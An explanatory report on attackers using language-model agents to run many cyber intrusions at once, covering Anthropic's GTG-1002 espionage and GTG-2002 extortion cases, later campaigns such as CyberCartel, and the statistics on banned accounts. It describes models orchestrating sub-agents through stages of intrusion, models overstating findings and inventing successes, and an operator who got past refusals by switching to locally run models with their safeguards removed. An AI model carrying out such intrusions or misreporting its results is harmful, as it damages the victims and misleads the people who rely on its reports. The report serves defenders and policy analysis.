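# Public language models used to run many intrusions at once, and the safeguards open to their providers

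## What does it mean for a language model to run several intrusions at once?

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems and whatever the intruder does once inside. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Since 2025, attackers have used language models that anyone can sign up for or download to break into many organisations at once, with one model dividing the work among copies of itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) brought the practice to public notice. It described how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had misused the company's Claude models.

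Most intrusions pass through the same few stages, whoever or whatever carries them out. The intruder first gathers information about the target's people and systems to find a weakness, then uses a weakness to gain unauthorized access. From there, the intruder moves through the network, taking over more accounts and machines. Finally, the intruder steals data or carries out some other goal, such as locking files for ransom. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides the sequence a little differently, into survey, delivery, breach and affect, and adds that a persistent attacker may repeat stages many times.

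### Adviser, operator, orchestrator

A model can play three roles when someone runs several intrusions at once. As an adviser, it answers questions, and a person does the work. As an operator of single steps, it carries out one task, for instance by writing and running a program, and a person reviews the result and decides what to do next. As an orchestrator, it splits the whole operation into tasks, assigns them to other agents, tracks their results and chooses the next step. The person may then do little more than name the targets and approve the riskier moves.

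Some evidence suggests that the third part is the one to worry about. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score. It had used the model for 30 recognised attack techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts had used it for more than 30. The group stood out because its software let the model chain techniques together and carry them out. This is weak statistical evidence, since it is one case scored by the company whose product the group misused. Still, it fits the point that a list of techniques doesn't show who is doing the planning.

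### Agents, scaffolds and sub-agents

An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps instead of only answering. The software around the model is called the scaffold, though some developers call it a harness, and it gives the model its tools, a memory and a work plan. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model then picks its next action.

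In a harmless case, a bank wants to check its own payment software for mistakes before release and gives the job to one agent, the lead. The lead reads the list of components and writes a brief for each part. One sub-agent gets the login pages, another the code that moves money, and a third the code that stores records. A sub-agent is usually a new instance of the same model, or a cheaper model, with its own instructions and its own context (the text a model can take into account at one time). The sub-agents work simultaneously and report back. The lead discards duplicates, has one sub-agent recheck a doubtful finding, and writes up the result for the bank's engineers.

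Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system of this kind that the company built to search the web. On an internal test, a lead agent with sub-agents did 90.2% better than a single agent using the lead's model. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter use, as an ordinary chat. The sub-agents also needed careful briefs, each with an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. When the briefs were vague, sub-agents repeated each other's searches.

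Teams have since grown much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. The scaffold gave each agent an isolated machine with a command line and a file editor, and access to a shared database for claiming tasks, leaving notes and logging finished work. The database matters because in earlier attempts at the proof, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

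A hierarchy among the agents also helps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined input and output, and have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with no clear order between them. Intrusions at separate organisations seem to suit the first arrangement. What an agent finds at one company seldom matters to the agent working on another, so the lead agent mostly hands out work and collects results.

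### Why parallel work matters

For decades, attackers have been able to reach millions of machines at once by sending out the same email or malicious software over and over. Attacks that need attention to each victim have been harder to scale. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, a targeted attacker can compete only by choosing victims worth much more than average, and there are few of those. In the paper's example, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. These economics help explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* concludes more generally that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because criminals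 have limited gains and real costs.

Both papers deal with ordinary internet users and with crime for profit. A state intelligence service need not profit from each victim, but it has a limited number of skilled people, and the NCSC pointed out that the groundwork for a single targeted attack can take months. So labour capped the number of organisations that one group could handle, whatever its motive.

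An orchestrating model raises that cap, because software now does much of the work that each target requires. The operator still has to pay those 15-fold token bills, but anyone with the money can start another hundred agents in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could train another hundred skilled intruders. In November 2026, *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, described a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. A month earlier, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on one criminal whose agents attacked more than 100 companies.

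### Scale, autonomy and harm

Accounts of these campaigns often conflate how many organisations the attacker targeted, how much the model did without a person, and how much damage followed. Knowing that one of these is large doesn't help much in estimating the other two.

Scale is the hardest of them to define, because writers count different things. Acronis counted the countries of the organisations that the operator targeted, and Harrison Dupré counted companies attacked. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds*, counts successes, giving 395 organisations compromised, while the figure in the headline measures speed. Attempts can far outnumber successes. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that it got into a handful of them.

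More attempts need not bring many more entries, either. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works this out for a single target with several layers of defence. Identical attempts, such as those of a self-copying worm, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI could make each attempt different. Suppose that each of n defences fails against a given attempt with probability p, independently of the rest. One attempt then gets through all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

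L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

A small number of extra defences can offset a very large increase in attempted intrusions. If an attacker must get past ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about one chance in a thousand of producing a breach. A million attempts would almost certainly produce one, but with 25 such defences the risk falls back below one in a thousand.

That comfort depends on the assumption that attackers don't learn. Lohn also considers an attacker who, having beaten a defence once, can beat it every time. Such an attacker needs only about n(1 − p)/p attempts. For two defences that each fail 2% of the time (n = 2, p = 0.02), this comes to 98, compared with roughly 2,500 for an attacker who learns nothing. The defender must then rely on noticing the attacker during those attempts. These calculations also cover only one target, whereas a campaign against many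 organisations can skip the well-defended ones. If 300 organisations each give the attacker a one-in-ten chance, about 30 of them will be breached. A company with many layers of defence therefore has more reason for comfort than the public does.

Autonomy is a separate matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. The paper's five levels are named for the user's role, from least to most autonomy for the agent: operator (who does most of the planning), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The people behind the 2025 campaign look like approvers on this scale. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but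 people still chose the targets and authorised the move from reconnaissance to intrusion.

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from end to end when they published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February. They attributed this to agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were and failing to recover from simple errors. The Fermat run nine months later suggests that agents have quickly become less prone to these failures, at least on a problem where a computer checks every step.

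Harm depends on whose systems the intruder enters and what happens there. One intrusion that stops a hospital's computers can do more damage than a hundred that copy old marketing files, however automated they are. Even careful measures can mix harm with other factors. The risk score that Guru and colleagues use adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They chose to add instead of multiplying so that a user who builds working malicious software still registers when nobody has found a victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but a high score doesn't show that damage was done, and they warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

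### Permission and dual use

In a penetration test, an organisation authorises experts, or nowadays AI systems, to simulate an attack on its own computers so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. The testers examine the network, enter it and move through it much as a criminal would, but with the organisation's permission. Specialists call such work dual use because it serves both defenders and attackers. The problem is older than language models. In 2016 the NCSC was already warning that attackers use the tools made for penetration testers.

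A model may now have to tell an authorised test from an unauthorised intrusion. The permission for a test is set out in a contract between the tester and the owner of the systems. A user can say they have that permission, and the model cannot confirm the claim from the conversation alone. This is one reason why refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is hard to apply here. Declining everything that resembles an attack would not solve the problem, because overly aggressive safeguards hamper the defenders who need the same help, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

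### Hosted and open-weight models

How much anyone can observe of these intrusions depends on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted model, and every reply, passes through servers where its provider, the company that develops the model and offers it to the public, can observe use and cut it off. The provider can see more when the model acts as an agent than when it acts as an adviser, because the results of each tool go back to the model as text. A long operation can therefore leave much of its history in the provider's records. Security researchers have found experimental malicious software that contacts a hosted model while running, and Bengio and colleagues note that providers can easily disrupt it by closing the attacker's account.

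However, a provider sees only what users do with its own model, as Anthropic acknowledged about Claude, and not what they do by hand or with a competitor's model. It may not know who the user is, or whether an intrusion that the model reported as successful actually succeeded.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model's behaviour depends on. When people run the model on their own machines, the developer has no requests to examine and no account to close. The developer also can't recall the copies or force an update on them, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than with a hosted model. There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can study the model, and an organisation can use it on sensitive data, including its own unrepaired security flaws, without sending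 that data to anyone. If users run the model on rented servers, the server company may be able to observe something even though the developer can't. An attacker can also use open-weight and hosted models in the same operation, in which case the hosted model's provider sees only the part that passes through its own servers.

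## What happened in the first reported campaigns?

Anthropic made two such campaigns public in 2025. A lone criminal ran one, and the company attributed the other to the Chinese state. Both depended on Anthropic's model, Claude, and nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the company. Earlier misuse had been more modest. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, told the US Congress that the government-backed attackers Google tracked had until recently used AI mainly for routine tasks such as troubleshooting, research and writing.

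### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic calls this actor GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for people and groups who misuse AI. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking the files and selling the key as many extortionists do. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within two or three days, and Anthropic mentions that some demands were higher.

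The model did hands-on work at every stage. It scanned thousands of internet-facing access points for weak ones, helped the criminal get into networks and move through them, wrote malicious software, and sorted the stolen records, which included patient files, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and drafted a separate ransom note for each. The criminal chose victims based on where the scans found weaknesses.

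Anthropic has given different accounts of how much of the work the person did. In August, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported that the criminal had let Claude make both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to steal. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that the model was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when comparing this case with the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that people had remained very much in the loop and had directed the operation.

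Both descriptions can be true, because a model can carry out the work of every stage while a person decides what it should do next. In this case, the person had also supplied stolen access to victims' networks and a standing file of preferred methods. Claude was therefore mostly an operator and sometimes an adviser, and the criminal still orchestrated much of the campaign.

The figure of 17 is uncertain. Anthropic's full report describes the campaign as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in the previous month, while its summary says the criminal targeted them, and The Japan Times wrote that the scheme had "impacted" them. Gizmodo reported that the operation had lasted more than three months, so the total could be higher. It also reported that it was unclear how many victims had paid. The ransom notes Anthropic published are simulations its staff made for illustration, so outsiders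 can't check the originals.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what its most advanced models can do, testified at the same hearing as Hansen. His written testimony says Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group may therefore have kept some access for about three and a half weeks. Anthropic published its account on 13 November.

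The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Graham told Congress that most of the attempts had failed. SC Media calculated that the handful of confirmed intrusions made up roughly 10 to 17% of the targets, and suggested that either good defences or a weak method could explain the low rate. It's hard to choose between these explanations because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets.

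Some coverage soon reported the number of targets as the number of victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is one of the more careful articles on the case, but it opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its November report doesn't explain why, and most of the public reasons come from its staff. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. Graham added that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese holidays. Working hours are better evidence of the operators' time zone than of who employed them, though. Klein said that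 he couldn't disclose all the evidence. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution.

The choice of model also puzzled people. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build something in-house, where no American company could watch, and she concluded that the group wanted to be seen. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recounts that a security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. Graham told Congress that the group had to use American models because they were the best, and that limits on China's access to advanced chips had kept them ahead. This is plausible, but it also supported the export controls that Anthropic was urging Congress to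 maintain.

### Who did what

Klein told CyberScoop that the most difficult part of the system was building the scaffold, which took a lot of human labour before any intrusion began. Once it was ready, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start. From Anthropic's account, the work then divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Built the scaffold, chose the targets and misled the model about the purpose |
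| Gathering information | Examined several targets at once, keeping the work on each separate | Reviewed the results |
| Getting in | Looked for weaknesses, tested them and wrote up the findings | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
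| Handover | Kept records of the operation throughout | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If "campaign" here means the work against one target, as the full report's wording suggests, then 30 targets would have needed at most 120 to 180 such decisions. The real number was probably lower, because most attempts failed and many would never have reached the later approvals. This is little supervision for 30 organisations, but a person still had to be available to provide it.

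It's less clear how much of the orchestrating Claude did. Anthropic credits it with splitting attacks into tasks for sub-agents, but also says in the same report that the scaffold's own logic tracked progress, moved the operation from one stage to the next and gathered the results. So ordinary software that people had put together seems to have done part of the job, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much.

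Klein told CyberScoop that usage logs showed the group operating mostly from nine to six, with no work at weekends. A fully autonomous system could have kept running overnight, so the pauses suggest that the model soon reached decisions it had to leave to a person, or that the operators didn't want it running while they were away.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

The most widely repeated claim about the case is that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic has described that work in several ways. The full report refers to "tactical work" and separately estimates the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort". The summary applies the 80 to 90% figure to "the campaign", and Graham's written testimony applies it to the campaign's tasks. In his spoken statement, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he applied it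 to work that had previously required humans.

The model's share of the tactical work is different from its share of the whole campaign, because tactical work leaves out choosing the targets and presumably building the scaffold. If, hypothetically, people spent 100 hours building the scaffold, and the tactical work then took 85 hours from the model and 15 from people, the model would have done 85% of the tactical work but only 42.5% of the work on the whole campaign.

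Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no counts or formula. The estimate must have involved some judgement. If it were simply the model's share of requests, it would be above 99%, because a model that sends several requests a second makes far more of them than a person who gives a few approvals.

A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim about speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request. It doesn't show how many of the choices the model made, since a scaffold can send requests automatically according to rules that people wrote.

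Two examples in Anthropic's full report allow a rough check. In one, the model searched for a weakness and then used it to get in, which took 1 to 4 hours of its time and 2 to 10 minutes of a person's. If h is the human time and m is the model's time, the human share is

h / (h + m)

The human share of the total time ranges from just under 1%, when the person is quick and the model is slow (2 / (2 + 240)), to about 14%, when the person is slow and the model is quick (10 / (10 + 60)). In the other example, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting records from a database and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes, which also gives a human share of about 1 to 14%.

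Measured by time, the model did roughly 86 to 99% of the work in these examples, which is if anything more than the headline figure. But there are only two examples, and Anthropic chose them. Failed attempts may have taken people much more time.

The share of time people spent on an operation doesn't show how much it depended on them. In the first example, the 2 to 10 minutes of human work included the decision to break in, and without that approval the intrusion would have stopped, however many hours the model had already worked. The group also needed the model, since it would otherwise have had to find far more staff. Credit for the operation can't be divided by percentage because it would have failed without either one.

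If a fraction a of the work no longer needs people, the same staff can handle 1 / (1 − a) times as many targets, which is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. The upper figure fits the estimates of Klein and Graham, who both compared the model's contribution to the work of about ten people. These estimates all come from one company, and perhaps from one calculation, so they don't confirm each other. Even if the true fraction were only 50%, each person could attack twice as many organisations.

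### False findings and ordinary tools

The model made a lot of mistakes. It produced passwords that didn't work, presented public information as an important discovery, and reported successes that hadn't happened. According to Anthropic's full report, it "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" made up data, while Graham told Congress that it had "frequently hallucinated". None of these accounts gives an error rate.

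A test of a different system gives some idea of what the rate might be. In written testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, cybersecurity investor Michael Coates described a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of the weaknesses it reported were valid. Such an agent would clearly be useful to an attacker, who would still waste time on nearly one in five of its findings.

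Checking the model's claims cut into the labour it saved. Suppose a four-hour run ends with a ten-minute human review, which takes up 4% of the total time. If someone also spends five minutes checking each of 20 claims from the run, the human share rises to about 31%. Software can easily do some of this checking, such as testing whether a password opens an account. Deciding whether a stolen document is secret or valuable takes more judgement, so false findings were probably more of a burden when the group was assessing what it had stolen than when it was trying to get in.

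The mistakes also make the handful of intrusions that Anthropic validated more reliable evidence than any success the model reported. They can also reveal that attackers are using language models. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded that another group, thought to have links to China, was using them, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense, as The Stack noted.

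According to Anthropic, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that penetration testers use, and focused its own development on connecting that software to the model. Claude wrote some code for the particular weaknesses it found, but Graham acknowledged that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that the operational impact should be about zero because existing defences can probably detect well-known tools. But Anthropic warned that the method could spread quickly because it depends so little on rare skills or private software.

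Both can be right, because known tools are easier to catch, but only for organisations that are looking. Daniel Card, another security researcher, came close to making this point while mocking the report. The Stack quoted him complaining that most organisations can't get people to choose decent passwords or repair the servers they know about, and that attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. If so, ordinary tools are enough against many targets.

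### The dispute over autonomy and novelty

Some critics in November 2025 questioned Anthropic's motives. Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake, since it had published open-weight models. The Stack recalled that in 2024 an Anthropic security chief had promoted its model's ability to find serious software flaws with an example in which the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

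A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, but outsiders had little to check here. A security specialist who goes by djnn complained that not much in the report could be verified. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, although Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing technical traces of the attack privately.

Other critics questioned the claim of autonomy itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure. She thought that chaining complex stages without human checks was still difficult, and that the case looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought much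 of the account was plausible but probably overstated. The details he found credible included the model's invented findings and the small number of successful intrusions. A company that only wanted to advertise its model might well have left those out.

Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline, which seems about right. Anthropic's report went further, calling it a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The critics had a point about that wording, because people who approve each major stage are intervening, even if only briefly.

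Mitrokotsa's more serious objection was that existing software and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but raised the same issue. According to CyberScoop, she wrote that outsiders did not yet know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway.

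Attackers have used simple programs to scan many organisations at once for years, so parallel scanning alone shows little about what a language model adds. Simple programs are poor at interpreting an unfamiliar system, writing code to exploit the weakness they find there and judging which stolen files matter. Anthropic reports that Claude did all three. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing the campaign with one that the same group ran without a language model, and no such comparison exists.

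Some outside evidence suggested that the account was technically plausible. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar system with a publicly available OpenAI model and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. The Stanford test that Coates cited also supports the account's plausibility. Together they make it hard to argue that models of the time couldn't have done the work, though neither confirms what happened in September.

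The two sides disagreed less about the attacks' novelty than the headlines suggested. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that he was worried by how much of the orchestration the AI had handled. Coates similarly argued to Congress that AI was cutting the time, cost and skill an attack requires, which would bring full-scale attacks to small businesses that well-equipped attackers had previously ignored. Saade agreed that tools like Claude give attackers speed and scale, but she wondered whether that was enough to make them choose language models over other kinds of automation.

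In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using GTG-1002's way of working, and that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

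## How widespread has the practice become since?

Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated now works like GTG-1002, but this doesn't show how many such attackers there are. By early December 2026, AI providers, security companies and journalists had described roughly a dozen further campaigns in which agents targeted several organisations, although some of these may be the same campaign under different names. Nobody has a full count, and the evidence consists of one statistical study and a growing number of individual cases.

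### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published the statistical study in June 2026. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company banned others too, but the researchers kept only those for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The sample therefore includes only attackers who used Claude, were caught and left clear evidence of their techniques.

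Few of these accounts used Claude to run a whole intrusion. Two-thirds had it write malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after getting in. Even so, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, an agent that can carry out tasks as well as give advice. In the second half of the year, the work shifted somewhat towards live break-ins. Searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the building of attack tools fell by 12%.

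The study can't show how many of the 832 attacked several organisations at once. ATT&CK has entries for single techniques, such as stealing passwords, but none for a model that plans an operation and chooses the next step. Guru and colleagues could therefore count almost everything except orchestration, and they are now discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover it.

Their risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds up threat profile, model contribution and impact so that an account stays visible when one of them is missing. In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent ends up with a program that can spread by itself. The beginner has no harmful intent, so multiplying the parts would give a score of zero, even though the model has produced something dangerous.

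Adding the parts also has a drawback, because it can give the same score to a dangerous tool that nobody has used and a middling attack on a real victim. If each part runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally, an account with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, and so does an account with 0.6 on all three. Multiplying the parts would give the first account 0 and the second about 0.22.

The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If the attackers themselves hadn't changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching risky accounts relative to low-risk ones:

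(0.561 / 0.439) / (0.335 / 0.665) ≈ 2.5

That is a large rise for half a year, but not an absurd one. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 near the midpoint of the study and then had good reason to look for similar users. Some of the rise is probably real, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. A repeat of the study would be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since used these findings to adjust the automated systems that look for high-risk users. The repeat would probably find more of them even if nothing else changed.

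The attackers' technical skill was a weak guide to their risk. When the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, it correlated with the rest of the score at only r = 0.28. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide, at r = 0.27. Each measure could account for 7 to 8% of the variation in risk (r²).

Selection could have weakened both correlations, though. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either skilled or asking for something alarming, the sample leaves out people who are neither, which makes skill and risk look less connected than they are. The result still matters to investigators, who mostly see the same kind of sample, but it's weaker evidence that skill has stopped mattering among attackers in general.

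GTG-1002 is the extreme case, with a score of 100 despite an ordinary range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to its scaffold. The scaffold probably explains much of it, but the group also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and impact counts towards the score regardless of who or what does the planning. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, but part of that gap also comes from the scoring method, which gives this technique one of the highest weights.

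### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives a target count for four of them.

| Group | Who ran it | Organisations targeted | Entries described | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 | At least 8 | Chose targets and adjusted the automated workflows |
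| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | 3 | Built the system, used its results and took part in break-ins |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | No number given | Set the scope of the work for each target |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 | Picked political targets and gave the agents their tasks |

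The numbers of targets aren't strictly comparable. For GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to a known Russian state group, the figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans. Anthropic also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so the total depends on whether a scan counts as an attack. The eight entries are organisations whose email the group stole. The group also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the 20 targets as organisations the campaign "hit", which is easy to read as 20 breaches.

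It is also unclear how much the spies did themselves. Anthropic writes that the spies stepped in mainly to refine the workflows, but elsewhere that a person made each targeting decision. Both statements can be true if choosing a target took little time, as it did for GTG-1002.

GTG-10007 came closest to the arrangement of a lead agent and many helpers. One agent divided the work among sub-agents, and the system saved its target lists and progress so it could resume later. Thirteen other agents collected public material on a schedule, even when no operator was present. But the operators did hands-on work only against organisations in China, while their agents examined foreign governments. The agents could survey far more organisations than the operators had time to handle, which may be one reason Anthropic describes only three break-ins among about 50 targets.

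GTG-50020, by contrast, found one method that worked against an AI company and repeated it, with slight changes, against about 30 more in four days. As Lohn's analysis of identical attacks would predict, attempts this similar tend to succeed or fail together, so the criminal may not have had 30 independent chances of success. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

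The activist behind GTG-50029 got into at least a third of the 42 targets. These included political parties, news organisations and think tanks in Europe, which may be less well defended than banks or ministries. Working alone with access keys stolen from paying customers, the activist also built a search service that combined the stolen files with older leaks. Anyone who found it could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name.

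A fifth case makes counting harder still, because a single intrusion can have hundreds or thousands of victims, and the total depends on which is counted. Anthropic investigated several people whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and took the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Another got the data of thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

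Agents did nearly all the work in one of these thefts, which reached more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. But Anthropic also found that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report. Automation seems to have made more attacks practical without reliably making the most serious ones more damaging.

### Campaigns that outsiders found

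Security companies have since found other cases. The one with the most targets involves CyberCartel, a criminal group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012. In October 2026, Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, named after the group's attack system, described how the group had used commercial models to target more than 400 banks, payment providers and other financial organisations. Straiker, a startup that sells security for AI agents, obtained a snapshot of the group's working files after CyberCartel made a security mistake.

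The system used models from three companies. One Claude agent set an objective and passed it to four others. Three of them debated how to proceed, and the fourth decided. Copies of Grok, xAI's model, analysed the data that came back. The system also used Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Straiker doesn't know why the group wanted its agents to debate, and it didn't test whether four worked better than one.

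The snapshot contained 4,493 stolen records and more than 270 reports on attacks against real organisations. Smith (2026) reports in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* that Vinay Pidathala, who leads AI security research at Straiker, said models had generated all the reports and his team saw no sign of manual work. This is good evidence that the group had automated much of the labour, though the reports don't prove that the attacks worked. About 85% of the stolen records were email addresses or account numbers, which also don't show how many institutions the group entered.

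Straiker did not check the outcome for any individual target, and it is withholding the number of organisations that CyberCartel compromised while they deal with the consequences. The figure of 400 counts targets, but the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* said the group had stolen passwords and details from over 400 institutions. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) was more careful, noting that Straiker had named no banks and that the extent of the damage still needed independent confirmation.

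Two of Anthropic's cases allow a rough estimate. CyberCartel would have broken into 24 institutions at GTG-10007's rate of three entries for every 50 targets, or about 133 at GTG-50029's rate. The true number could fall outside this range, since banks differ from think tanks and both rates come from incomplete counts.

The campaign that Acronis described in November 2026 had a similar gap between attempted and confirmed breaches. One person in Taiwan used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches only at universities and providers of emergency services, but the harm there was serious because the operator stole medical and personal data.

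Commercial models helped this operator build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or break in, so the operator switched to locally run models with their refusal training removed. These models were less capable and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and produced more output than one person could handle. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for guidance, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment. Giving the agents more autonomy saved the operator time but lost at least one potentially valuable target.

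A campaign can do a lot of damage with few targets. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reported on 30 November that the security company had found an attacker's server exposed on the internet. Agents had broken into three companies that process card payments and stolen the details of 737,793 cards, along with more than four million other records. The CyberCartel snapshot covered more than 100 times as many organisations, but the number of cards stolen here was over 160 times its total number of records.

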